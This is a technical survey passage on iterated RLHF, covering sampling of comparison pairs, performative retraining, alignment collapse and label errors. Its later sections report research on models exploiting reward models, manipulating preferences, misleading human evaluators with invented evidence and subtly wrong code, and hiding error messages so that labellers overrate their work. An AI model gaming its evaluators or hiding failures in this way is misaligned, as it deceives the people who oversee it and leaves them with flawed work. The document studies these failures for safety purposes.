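Coverage can be very poor in practice. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, point out that the average probability ratio in Anthropic's training exceeded $e^{25}$, about 72 billion. They also measured a divergence of 456 nats between two Gemma chat models of different sizes. They conclude that a dataset collected in advance is unlikely to be enough to learn the best policy.

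These figures probably overstate the problem, because the ratio for a long completion multiplies many small differences in wording. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, use a less strict definition based on features of completions instead of exact texts. If only length and tone affect quality, for example, the data must vary enough in length and tone but needn't contain any particular sentence. This definition helps only if the reward model has learned to recognise the features that affect quality.

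### Two draws from the current policy

The simplest rule is to sample two completions for each prompt from the current policy, have a labeller choose between them, update the policy on the whole batch, and repeat. Kim and colleagues prove that, with large enough batches, this improves coverage without deliberate exploration. The first batch moves the policy into a region around the best policy. Every policy in that region covers the best policy better than the starting policy did, so the next batch is more informative.

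In their analysis, the number of labels needed to bring the policy's error down to $\varepsilon$ grows with $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ when the pairs are fresh samples, but can grow with $1/\varepsilon^2$ when every pair comes from the starting policy. At these rates, reaching an error of 0.01 takes twice as many labels as reaching 0.1 with fresh samples, and 100 times as many with pairs from the starting policy. This advantage can't last indefinitely, because each noisy label carries a limited amount of information. At high enough accuracy, halving the error takes about four times as many labels under any sampling rule.

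The proof also assumes that the best policy's completions still vary along every feature in the model, which rules out the case where they become too similar for a comparison of two draws to be informative. Kim and colleagues propose avoiding this assumption by adding completions from a sampler designed before training to spread the comparisons across features.

### The current policy against an older one

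Developers can get more varied pairs by taking one completion from the current policy and one from an earlier snapshot, as Anthropic and Meta did.

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) analyses an extreme case in which the older policy is always a fixed reference, usually the starting policy. Its guarantee for this rule requires the existing comparisons to have good coverage. Chen and colleagues object that the comparisons become lopsided as the current policy improves. Once the current policy is 5 points better than the starting policy, it wins 99.3% of the time, even if it could still improve a lot.

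Their solution is to train against a fixed older policy for a while, then replace it with the newly trained policy, and repeat. They prove that, with a suitable exploration bonus, this makes the number of labels needed grow polynomially rather than exponentially with the range of scores. The theory therefore favours comparing against recent snapshots over comparing against the starting policy.

### Best against worst

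The recipe in *RLHF Workflow* widens the gap within each pair:

1. Sample eight completions to a prompt, four at temperature 1.0 and four at 0.7. A lower temperature makes the policy favour its most probable tokens more strongly.
2. Score all eight with a reward model.
3. Pair the highest-scoring completion with the lowest-scoring one, and drop the pair if they are identical.
4. Train the policy on these pairs and those from earlier rounds.

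In the earlier example, true quality has a variance of 1 and the reward model's error has a variance of 0.25. The best- and worst-scoring of eight completions differ in true quality by about 2.5 standard deviations on average, compared with 1.1 for two random completions. If the gaps are small, confirming which completion is better takes about a fifth as many labels for the best-worst pair as for the random pair.

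The rule does little for coverage, though. The best of eight completions comes from a distribution at most 1.2 nats from the policy's, so kinds of completion that the policy has almost stopped producing will still be missing. The reward model also picks the pairs, so labellers learn little about differences that don't affect its scores.

After three iterations of 20,000 prompts each, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on best-against-worst pairs won 31.3% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark that corrects for length, while one trained with ordinary offline DPO won 22.5%. But the same reward model picked and labeled each pair, so the result shows only that the policy learned more of what the reward model already rewarded. The experiment didn't test whether such pairs would help people correct the reward model.

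Ye and colleagues used a milder version, pairing an ordinary sample with the winner of a tournament among four samples. They also trained their policy for three iterations, using an 8-billion-parameter model as the labeller. It won 17.7% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, while an offline version won 9.4%. They iterated and changed the sampling rule at the same time, so the gain could have come from either change.

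### Pairs that would reduce uncertainty

The more a label would change the reward model's predictions, the more useful the pair is to compare. If the model already predicts the labeller's choice probabilities well, neither a large nor a small reward gap is a good reason to choose a pair. Xiong and colleagues make this criterion precise for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. A comparison is informative about a feature's weight only if the two completions differ in that feature. Suppose 900 past pairs differed by one unit of length and 100 by one unit of formality. Uncertainty about a weight shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs that differ in that feature, so it is three times as large for formality, and the next pair should differ in formality.

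Xiong and colleagues propose an algorithm that uses two policies. The main policy is the best one according to the comparisons so far. The exploring policy differs from it in the most uncertain directions, but only as far as the expected information justifies. They prove that this algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy even if the initial data have poor coverage. With $d$ features, the number of labels needed to get within $\varepsilon$ of optimal grows roughly with $d^2/\varepsilon^2$.

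Other methods build exploration into the training objective. When several reward models fit the comparisons about equally well, these methods favour one under which the best achievable policy would score highly. The policy then tries completions that might be very good, and if labellers dislike them, the next reward model gives them lower scores. *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data* (2026) describes one such method, XPO, as a way to reach good completions that the starting policy would not produce. Chen and colleagues changed the exploration bonus to reward a high predicted chance of beating the older policy instead of a high score. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this change as part of a wider shift in the theory.

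### What the guarantees assume

Kim, Chen, Song, Xiong and their colleagues assume that labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model with a fixed true reward. Under this assumption, labellers make random mistakes that average out with more labels. Ye and colleagues drop Bradley-Terry and allow people to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, but still assume that a fixed function gives the probability of each choice. None of these proofs protects against labellers who consistently prefer the worse completion, because the researchers define quality by what labellers choose.

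The proofs also assume that the reward model could be exactly right. Xiong and colleagues assume that the true reward is linear in features the algorithm already knows. Kim and colleagues assume that the best policy belongs to a similarly simple family, and Ye and colleagues assume that the true preference function belongs to a known finite set. If these assumptions fail, some error can remain no matter how much data labellers provide.

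Even then, Xiong and colleagues' exploring algorithm is guaranteed only to produce a good policy in at least one round. Each round may not improve on the last, so developers still need separate data to pick the best one. The required number of rounds grows slightly faster than the number of features, whereas the trials described here ran only three rounds.

The algorithms in the proofs also differ from the ones people run. No exact formula exists for a neural network's uncertainty, so Xiong and colleagues suggest using model snapshots, different sampling temperatures and best-of-$n$ instead. These methods may produce varied pairs, but without the proofs' guarantee.

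### Does careful selection save labels?

Asghari and colleagues estimate uncertainty directly by adding 100 small networks to the reward model, each starting from different random weights and learning from the same choices. For each prompt, the policy writes 16 completions, which make 120 pairs. Every network predicts the probability that one completion in a pair will beat the other, and the labeller sees the pair on which these predictions vary most. In one example, the task was to say whether a passage was positive or negative. The predictions varied least for the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and most for "positive" and "Neutral."

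With a 9-billion-parameter policy, fewer than 20,000 choices matched the result of offline RLHF with 200,000. The thousandfold saving at a million choices is an extrapolation. Even the tenfold saving can't be credited to selection alone, because the method also updated the policy and reward model continuously and included a change that kept training from collapsing. The labeller was a separate, large reward model that sampled its choices from Bradley-Terry probabilities, as the theory assumes.

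*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) keeps a running estimate of each response's quality and of how uncertain that estimate is, and uses both to choose one pair of responses per prompt. It reports that the resulting datasets matched or beat those from earlier methods while being one-sixth the size.

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, trained policies with up to 7 billion parameters using online DPO and compared choosing pairs at random with choosing them by an active selection rule, under the same labelling budget. Active selection didn't produce consistently higher win rates, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. They suggest that fresh samples from a capable model are already varied enough for random pairs to work well.

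Active selection did help when training was fragile. On a harmlessness task with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma policy, random selection lowered average benchmark accuracy by 10 to 12 percentage points, with large differences between runs because some collapsed. With active selection, accuracy hardly changed. The effect was much smaller for stronger models.

These results may be compatible because the selection rules differ. Oh and colleagues chose the prompts on which the policy's completions varied most, then took the pairs with the largest score gap implied by the policy's probabilities. The policy often already predicts the outcome of such pairs confidently, while Asghari and colleagues looked for pairs whose outcome was in dispute. Oh and colleagues also used a method without a separate reward model, and Asghari and colleagues found that such methods were not competitive in their setting.

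Comparing two completions sampled from the current policy is a sensible default for a new round. They are easy to generate, and they train the reward model on what the policy now writes. Selecting pairs by disagreement looks more promising than selecting them by score gap, especially when people supply the labels and their work costs more than the computation. Neither method can recover a kind of completion that is missing from the samples, so a developer who suspects one is missing has to get completions from another source, such as an older snapshot or a different model.

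## Can retraining make the reward model's errors worse?

The reward model influences which completions people compare, because the policy trains on its scores before writing them. An error in the reward model can therefore affect the new comparisons that assumption (b) relies on to correct it. Whether retraining reduces the error or makes it worse depends on how the policy and the reward model change in response to each other.

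### Retraining on data that a model has changed

A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic et al., 2020) studies the effects of repeatedly retraining a model on data that its own predictions have changed.

Let $\varepsilon$ be the most that the data can move for each unit of change in the model. Let $\gamma$ be the minimum curvature of the loss, and $\lambda$ the fastest rate at which its slope changes as the model or the data change. If we retrain two different models, each on the data it produces, the distance between them is multiplied by at most

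$$\frac{\varepsilon\lambda}{\gamma}$$

If this factor is below 1, repeated retraining converges to a single performatively stable model, which further retraining leaves unchanged. If it is 1 or more, retraining may never converge.

Suppose a model predicts a number $\theta$, and the outcome is then $1 + k\theta$. With squared error, $\lambda$ equals $\gamma$, so retraining converges if $k$ is between −1 and 1. Full retraining sets the next prediction to the last outcome. A more cautious version moves the prediction only halfway to that outcome.

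| $k$ | Full retraining, starting from 0 | Moving halfway each time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 1.5, 1.75, and on towards 2 | 0.5, 0.88, 1.16, and on towards 2 |
| −1 | 1, 0, 1, alternating forever | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 1, 2.5, 4.75, growing forever | 0.5, 1.13, 1.91, growing forever |

Smaller updates help when retraining overshoots, as it does with $k = -1$. With $k = 1.5$, each prediction pushes the outcome further in the same direction, so smaller updates only delay the runaway. The survey *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes regularised retraining, which slows the updates and prevents large jumps between rounds.

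In the example about answer length, the step size $s$ determines how strongly the reward model affects the data. If the policy restarts from 50 words every round, each new slope equals $3 - 2s \times (\text{old slope})$, so the loop converges only for steps below 0.5. At 0.5, the first round reaches the ideal 200 words. The line fitted there is flat, so the restarted policy stays at 50 words in the next round, and the loop alternates between the two lengths. If the policy instead continues from the previous round, the loop converges for steps below 1. Restarting therefore doesn't make every loop more stable, although it was the safest choice in Wolf and colleagues' experiments.

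For language models, a strong KL penalty partly serves this purpose by limiting how far a small change in the reward model can move the policy. With a penalty as weak as Anthropic's, developers have to rely mostly on early stopping.

Retraining can also converge to a bad model, as the 100-word answer showed. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a more extreme case, in which retraining converges to the worst possible model. Suppose the loss is $\theta^2/2 - \theta z$ and the data are $z = 0.75\theta$. Each round of retraining sets $\theta$ to the current $z$, so $\theta$ shrinks towards zero. But once we count the model's effect on its own data, its loss is $-\theta^2/4$, which is highest at zero. Perdomo and colleagues do prove that stable models are close to the best ones if the data respond weakly and the loss is curved enough. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*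 (2026) shows that a wide class of online algorithms becomes stable. A developer therefore can't infer that the policy is good just because the reward model has stopped changing.

### A policy that moves first

*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to the RLHF loop by modeling it as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy is the leader, because its completions determine what the reward model trains on next, and the reward model is the follower.

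Let $\theta$ be the policy's parameters and $\phi$ the reward model's. Let $J(\theta, \phi)$ be the usual objective, average score minus the KL penalty, and $\phi^*(\theta)$ the parameters that the reward model would reach if it trained to convergence on completions from policy $\theta$. By the chain rule, changing the policy affects the objective in two ways:

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}J(\theta,\phi^*(\theta)) = \frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta} + \frac{\partial J}{\partial\phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}$$

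PPO follows only the term $\partial J/\partial\theta$, which treats the reward model as fixed. Gauthier and colleagues call the rest of the gradient the "parameter-steering" term. It measures how the policy's completions will change the reward model and how that change will affect the policy's score.

They show that including it is equivalent to ordinary training with a different score for each completion. If labellers report a completion's true quality $U(y)$ as a number and the reward model minimises squared error, that score is

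$$r(y) - \big(r(y) - U(y)\big)\; g^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\phi r(y)$$

Here $\nabla_\phi r(y)$ is the direction of change in the reward model's parameters that raises this completion's score fastest. The vector $g$ is the average of these directions over the policy's completions, and $H$ is the curvature of the reward model's loss. The product $g^\top H^{-1}\nabla_\phi r(y)$ is positive if retraining that raises this completion's score also raises the policy's average score.

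Suppose the product is positive and the reward model gives 8 points to a completion worth 5. The steering term then lowers the completion's score, because labellers will report 5 and retraining on that label will reduce scores generally. An underrated completion gets a bonus, because retraining on its label will raise scores generally.

Gauthier and colleagues argue that ordinary iterated RLHF omits this correction and therefore suffers from "alignment collapse", in which the policy exploits the reward model's errors and retraining on the resulting completions reinforces those errors. Their remedy, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), adds an approximation of the missing correction to the policy's objective.

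### Signal and noise

The simplest example replaces a completion with a list of 50 numbers. People care about three of them, called signal, and the other 47 are noise. True utility peaks at 10 when each signal number is 2 and each noise number is 0, and it falls quickly in every direction from there. The reward model multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Its signal weights start near 1, and its noise weights are small random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1.

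The errors are individually small, but 47 of them together have a typical magnitude of 0.69, compared with 1.73 for the three signal weights together. A policy that maximises the score minus a penalty for large outputs produces numbers proportional to the weights, so its output contains about 0.4 units of noise for each unit of signal.

Labellers then report the true utility of this output, and retraining changes each weight in proportion to the matching number in the output. Because the output is proportional to the weights, every weight grows or shrinks by the same percentage. Retraining can therefore change the overall size of the output but not its ratio of noise to signal.

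Gauthier and colleagues prove that this version of the loop settles on a suboptimal output. With their settings, typical initial errors and no weight decay, it works out as follows:

| Output | Amount of signal | Amount of noise | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ideal | 3.46 | 0 | 10 |
| The best that keeps the initial ratio of noise to signal | 2.99 | 1.19 | 6.1 |
| Where ordinary retraining settles | 4.13 | 1.63 | 3.9 |
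| The best for a policy that takes retraining into account | 3.35 | 0 | 9.96 |

Once ordinary retraining settles, the reward model is trained on only one output and predicts its utility, 3.9, exactly, so more labels of that output would change nothing. The model is still wrong about outputs with less noise, but the policy never produces them. This is as much a failure of assumption (c) as of (b), since labels on a few outputs with different amounts of noise would show that labellers dislike noise.

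The paper's simulation uses one small policy update per retraining instead of jumping to the optimum each time. Over 300 rounds, the ordinary policy's noise grew and its true utility fell, while the foresighted policy ended close to the ideal.

### What the experiments show

The exact steering term requires inverting an enormous matrix, so FPO uses an approximation that includes only how retraining on a completion would change that completion's own score. With numerical labels, the correction becomes $-(r - U)\lVert\nabla_\phi r\rVert^2$, which always penalises overrated completions. Developers don't know $U$, so a "lookahead" version estimates the error from the last two reward models. If the latest retraining lowered a completion's score, the completion was probably overrated, and the correction lowers its score further.

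Gauthier and colleagues first tested the version with access to $U$ in a ten-dimensional simulation, using a small neural network as the reward model. The ordinary policy approached the target and then drifted away, while the foresighted policy reached it.

Widening the reward model's two hidden layers from 32 to 256 units also largely removed the collapse, as did keeping every past label instead of only the latest 50. Keeping the latest 500 didn't reliably help. Collapse in this simulation therefore occurred mainly when the reward model was too small to represent the true utility or was no longer trained on old labels. Meta's reward models were large and trained on accumulated comparisons, so they were closer to the settings in which ordinary retraining did well.

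The language-model experiment trained Llama-3.2-1B for 500 iterations with one prompt each. At each iteration, the policy generated eight completions of at most 32 tokens and learned to imitate the one with the highest score or corrected score. The reward model then trained on a comparison between that completion and a reference response. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, judged the final policies' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions.

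| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with true preferences against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 |
| Lookahead FPO against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 |
| FPO with true preferences against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 |

FPO's large win over ordinary training is not a fair test of foresight, because only FPO had access to the true preferences when choosing what to imitate. Lookahead FPO, which didn't have that access, won 54.6% of the comparisons that weren't ties, with a one-sided p-value of 0.029. A two-sided test would give about 0.06, and each method was trained with only one random seed.

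The "true preferences" were also unusual because they came from a frozen copy of the policy's starting model, and a response's quality depended on the probability that copy assigned to it. Penalising completions that the reward model overrated by this standard is therefore much like adding another penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Such a penalty might well make answers more truthful even without the reasoning about future reward models.

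All three comparisons are between policies whose reward models kept retraining. None includes the starting policy or a policy trained against a frozen reward model, so the experiment can't show that retraining made the reward model's errors worse. Only the reward model's final layer was trainable, which also made collapse more likely than with a fully trainable network.

The theory assumes the reward model's loss is strongly convex, or bowl-shaped, so that each policy leads to exactly one best reward model. Gauthier and colleagues checked this assumption at 81 points during the ten-dimensional simulation, and it failed at every one. Even so, the approximate correction pointed in nearly the same direction as the version with the matrix inverse, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96.

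### When foresight corrects and when it manipulates

With the full steering term, training maximises the score the policy will receive after the reward model is retrained. This foresight therefore improves quality only if the labels tie that future score to quality. They do in the signal-and-noise example, because labellers report utility as a number and retraining makes the score match that number.

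Comparisons provide less information because they determine only the differences between scores. Gauthier and colleagues extend their theory to comparisons between the policy's completions and those of a fixed reference policy. But the objective is still the policy's own score rather than how far it exceeds the reference's, and the policy can raise its score without winning more comparisons.

The length example, where quality is $4L - L^2$, shows how much this can matter. Suppose labellers always compare the policy's answers with 50-word answers from the starting policy, and the reward model multiplies length by a slope. The slope that fits their choices is $3.5 - L$. The outcome depends on what training maximises:

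| What training maximises | Length it settles on | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| The current score, refitted every round | 3.5 | 1.75 |
| The score after retraining | 1.75 | 3.94 |
| The score after retraining, if length includes a 300-word prompt | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| The lead over the starting policy after retraining | 2 | 4 |

Ordinary retraining fails badly here even though every label is correct, and smaller steps don't help. As long as the policy's answers beat the 50-word ones, the reward model attributes this to their extra length, so the answers keep getting longer until they are no better than the policy's original answers. Foresight almost fixes this in the second row.

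In the third row, retraining leaves the reward model's errors worse than they were at the start. A 25-word answer loses to a 50-word one, which makes the reward model give length a high value. Every text then scores higher, including the prompt, and the policy gains more from this than it loses by writing a poor answer. Maximising the policy's lead over the starting policy removes this incentive, because the prompt adds the same amount to both scores.

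Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that the steering term gives a bonus to completions that push the reward model towards overrating them. FPO's approximation removes much of this danger when labels are numbers, because its correction then always penalizes overrated completions. When labels are comparisons, the correction can change sign, so an overrated completion can still get a bonus.

Ordinary training may avoid such manipulation because it is short-sighted. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, distinguish between whether an incentive is present and whether a learning algorithm reveals it. An incentive to change the data is present if changing the data would improve performance. It stays hidden if the algorithm wouldn't learn to change the data even with enough capacity and training.

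They tested this with a game in which an agent that cooperates loses half a point now and gains a full point on the next turn. Agents trained only on their immediate reward should never cooperate, and simple learners almost never did. The team then trained many agents side by side and regularly replaced the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best. Many agents learned to cooperate, although each still trained on its immediate reward. The copying favoured agents that benefited from their own earlier cooperation.

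They found a similar effect in a simulated news recommender, where showing an article increased users' interest in its topic. Copying the best recommenders improved accuracy, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, so weak models may give a false sense of safety.

In iterated RLHF, training each policy only on the current reward model's scores should mostly hide the incentive to influence the next reward model. Developers could reveal it by running several loops at once and keeping the policies that score highest after a few rounds. This selection could favour manipulation even if no policy represents the reward model's future. Krueger and colleagues also warn that a system trained on human feedback could improve its performance by changing people's preferences, and that retraining the reward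 model would then record the changed preferences as correct.

Their remedy was to move learners between copies of the environment, so that no learner benefited from the changes it had caused. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation. An equivalent for RLHF would be to train each policy against a reward model fitted to another policy's completions, but that would bring back the distribution shift that iteration is meant to reduce.

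### When people choose what the next model learns from

A loop can also amplify preferences without a separate reward model, for example when people keep the outputs they like and developers train the next model on those. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Game*, analyse a version with two curators. The model's owner filters its outputs for training, and the public then decides which of the new model's outputs to share. Each chooses from a pool of outputs, with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry model.

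With a large pool, an output 1 point better than the rest becomes 2.7 times as common relative to them each round. If it starts at 1% of all outputs, it reaches 60% after five rounds and more than 99% after ten. A reward model used as the curator would amplify a scoring error of 1 point just as quickly.

Falahati and colleagues find three long-run outcomes. If the owner and the public have the same favourite outputs, only those survive. If they share only some favourites, only the shared ones survive. If they share none, only favourites of the owner survive, and the public's preferences affect only which of these remain. They also prove that, unless the two sides' favourites are the same, no such process can at once preserve what each side alone likes best, give both equal influence, and reach a result that doesn't depend on the initial model.

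The owner's advantage depends on how the public's choices reach the next model. If both filters applied with equal force in every round and the pools were large, the outputs with the highest combined reward would come to dominate, whichever side chose first. The analysis also assumes that each model reproduces its training distribution perfectly, that preferences never change, and that the original data eventually become a negligible share of the total. *When Models Don’t Collapse* proves that, under standard statistical assumptions, models trained on their own uncurated outputs can avoid collapse if those outputs are added to the original data, but that collapse can be arbitrarily fast without those assumptions.

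Curation can move a model away from its curators' preferences. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies two models that train on each other's outputs. In its worked example, one model writes captions and the other draws images from them. Curation directly raises the one caption feature people care about by 1, but it also lowers another feature by 1. That drop feeds back through the image model and lowers the feature people care about by 1.5, so more curation reduces it by 0.5 overall.

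This is the effect at the system's stable point, and whether the models reach that point depends on how far each retraining moves them. If each model retrained fully, some deviations from the stable point would grow by 64% in each cycle. The system would converge on the worse captions only if each retraining moved a model at most about three quarters of the way to its fully retrained state.

Zhang and colleagues also tested two image generators, one whose curators preferred warm colours and one whose curators preferred cool ones. More curated data helped the warm-colour model when at most 30% of its synthetic data came from the other model, but hurt it when that share was larger. At those larger shares, the curated data contained many images chosen for the opposite preference. A test with two small language models showed almost no change on their target tasks, so there is little evidence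 yet that curation harms text models in this way.

### When one exploit replaces another

Gauthier and colleagues describe a second way for the loop to fail. Retraining corrects the error that the policy has been exploiting, but by then the policy has moved on to completions where the reward model is wrong in some other way. Each policy therefore exploits a new error, even though each reward model is better than the last on old completions.

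Cycles can arise even if the reward model makes no mistakes. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and the policy writes A 90% of the time and the others 5% each. If people always choose according to these preferences, C wins 92.5% of its comparisons with the policy's completions, A wins 50%, and B wins 7.5%. Training therefore favours C. Once C is common, B wins most often, and once B is common, A does. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that iterated preference training can oscillate like this if updates are aggressive and most compared completions come from the current policy. If preferences have a consistent order instead, the same settings can make the policy collapse onto a few completions. They also identify settings that guarantee convergence.

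Keeping old comparisons in the training data should prevent some cycles. If a reward model had 20 exploits and each round permanently fixed one, none would remain after 20 rounds. A reward model trained only on the newest comparisons could forget the first fix by then, and the cycle would start again. But there are a huge number of ways to exploit a reward model with language, and fixing one may leave a close variant untouched.

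*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) reports evidence of such variants. In simulations of historical regulation, language models searched for loopholes and the system added written rules to close them. New loopholes kept accumulating over 100 iterations. Many rules addressed an exploit's wording rather than its mechanism, so later exploits often worked the same way as earlier ones but looked more compliant. In simulations of drug patents and credit cards, the models adapted to the new wording and kept the underlying exploit.

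A retrained reward model might generalise better than a written rule, since it can learn from many examples what an exploit has in common with its variants. Wolf and colleagues found that the gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed over four rounds, the opposite of what we would expect if new exploits kept replacing old ones. However, their small policy may have missed some variants. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) instead adds penalties during training, and finds that the underlying reward model remains easy to exploit in multi-turn conversations. Developers could test whether retraining in a real loop fixes errors lastingly or only replaces them by scoring each round's completions with every later reward model and having people check the exploits that still score well.

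## What happens when people prefer the worse completion?

Many of the experiments so far used a gold model as the labeller, so the labels were correct by definition. Human labellers can be wrong, and assumption (d) holds only if their choices keep reflecting quality as completions improve.

A bad completion can get a high score because the reward model wrongly predicts that labellers will like it, or because labellers do prefer it. In the first case, fresh comparisons fix the error, because labellers reject the completion and the next reward model learns from their choices. In the second, the reward model predicts their choices correctly, so fresh comparisons only confirm the score.

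### Why more comparisons don't help

Suppose a prompt has a correct answer and a convincing wrong one, and labellers choose the wrong one 60% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula reproduces this rate if the wrong answer's score is higher by

$$\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

With unlimited comparisons, the reward model learns exactly this gap. With a small dataset, it might rank the pair correctly by luck. The chance that most comparisons favour the correct answer is 25% with 11 comparisons, 2% with 101, and practically zero with 1,001. Taking a majority vote among five labellers makes the problem worse, because the majority picks the wrong answer 68% of the time, which widens the gap to 0.77.

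Now suppose the starting policy writes the wrong answer 10% of the time and the correct one otherwise. With $\beta = 1$, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by 1.5. If each round measures the KL penalty from the previous round's policy, these factors multiply:

| Rounds completed | How often the policy writes the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 14% |
| 3 | 27% |
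| 5 | 46% |
| 10 | 87% |

With $\beta = 0.1$, a single round reaches 87%. Measuring every penalty from the starting policy prevents the build-up, since each round then ends at the same policy, but that policy is still worse than the starting one. The usual measurements would not reveal the problem, because the reward model predicts new choices as well as any model could and labellers prefer each policy to the one before.

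### Learning to convince

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens with real people. They trained models with 7 billion parameters, small by today's standards, on two tasks with known answers. The models chose between two answers and argued for their choice on QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset with passages of about 5,000 tokens, and wrote programs for APPS, a set of programming problems.

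One QuALITY reward model learned from people's judgements of similar arguments. Another learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on which of two models' replies is better. The team had too few human judgements to train a reward model for APPS, so it rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. This reward roughly matched how people checked programs in a pilot study.

Thirty-five evaluators with experience in reading and question-answering had three minutes to judge each QuALITY answer and could refer to the passage. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. The last column below covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after RLHF.

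| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs they accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| QuALITY, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more outputs after RLHF, but the share that were correct barely rose. In the first setting, they ended up wrong about a choice between two answers 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

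Evaluators used the full three minutes on QuALITY both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after it, so they weren't putting in less effort. The trained policy invented evidence that sounded more relevant, and its arguments contradicted themselves less often. Its wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests, and some of these programs passed every test. Rewarding true correctness instead made the policy more accurate, and its wrong outputs misled people far less often.

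### A dispute over the cause

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and concluded that faults in the setup may explain much of the effect. The QuALITY policy received only the opening of each passage. In 86% to 89% of cases, GPT-4o rated this excerpt as insufficient to determine the answer. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the passage. Because the policy usually lacked the information needed to determine the answer and the reward model couldn't check it, there was little for the policy to learn except persuasion.

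They reran the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model, full passages for both the policy and the reward model, and prompts that put the reasoning before the answer. This time accuracy rose with the score, reaching more than 70%. When they kept the new model and prompts but left text out of the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance instead of falling as the score rose, so the original pattern also depended on the older model or prompts.

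The rerun didn't include human evaluators, the other QuALITY reward model or the programming task. The code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

In a reply published with the online version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, the original team said it had deliberately limited the reward model's information, because people in a hurry can't check a long article either. But the 2024 paper had presented its pipeline as standard, and the critics found nothing in the paper about the missing text.

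Even so, human evaluators who had the passage accepted more wrong answers from a policy that had learned to persuade a judge without access to it. The dispute is about whether ordinary RLHF would produce such a policy, and the QuALITY experiments are weak evidence that it would. The experiments also stopped after one round. Another reward model trained on the evaluators' judgements would presumably have learned to accept many of the same errors, but the team didn't test this.

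### Labellers who see only part of the work

A chatbot may browse web pages or run commands that its user never sees. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF learns when labellers see only part of what a model did. In their theory, a labeller forms beliefs about what probably happened in the unseen parts, then tends to choose the option with the higher expected quality under those beliefs. With unlimited comparisons, ordinary RLHF maximises the average quality a policy appears to have, $J_{\text{obs}}$, rather than its true average quality, $J$.

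In one example, an agent installing software can suppress error messages. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the installation works half the time. A success is worth 10 points, a failure with a visible error −5, and a failure with a hidden error −6, because a hidden error is harder to repair. Not attempting the installation is worth 0. A labeller who sees an empty log thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure and an 80% chance that it didn't try, so the labeller gives the log an expected value of −1.2.

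| What the agent does | True quality $J$ | Apparent quality $J_{\text{obs}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Tries, and shows any error | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Tries, and hides any error | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −1.2 |

RLHF therefore teaches the agent to hide errors. This would change only if the labeller believed that at least 83% of empty logs came from hidden failures.

Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The policy looks better because labellers overestimate it more, though the definition doesn't require any intent to deceive. They call the opposite problem *overjustification*, in which the policy does worse work to stop labellers from underestimating it. A doctoral student does the same by spending a whole meeting justifying last week's work to a supervisor, which leaves no time to plan the next step.

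They prove that at least one of these must occur whenever the policy that RLHF considers best isn't truly best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best to labellers. The argument is short. Let $E^+$ be the average amount by which labellers overestimate a policy's work, and $E^-$ the average amount by which they underestimate it. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = E^+ - E^-$$

The RLHF policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the truly best policy, so its $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ is larger. Its $E^+$ must therefore be larger or its $E^-$ smaller. The theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the labeller.

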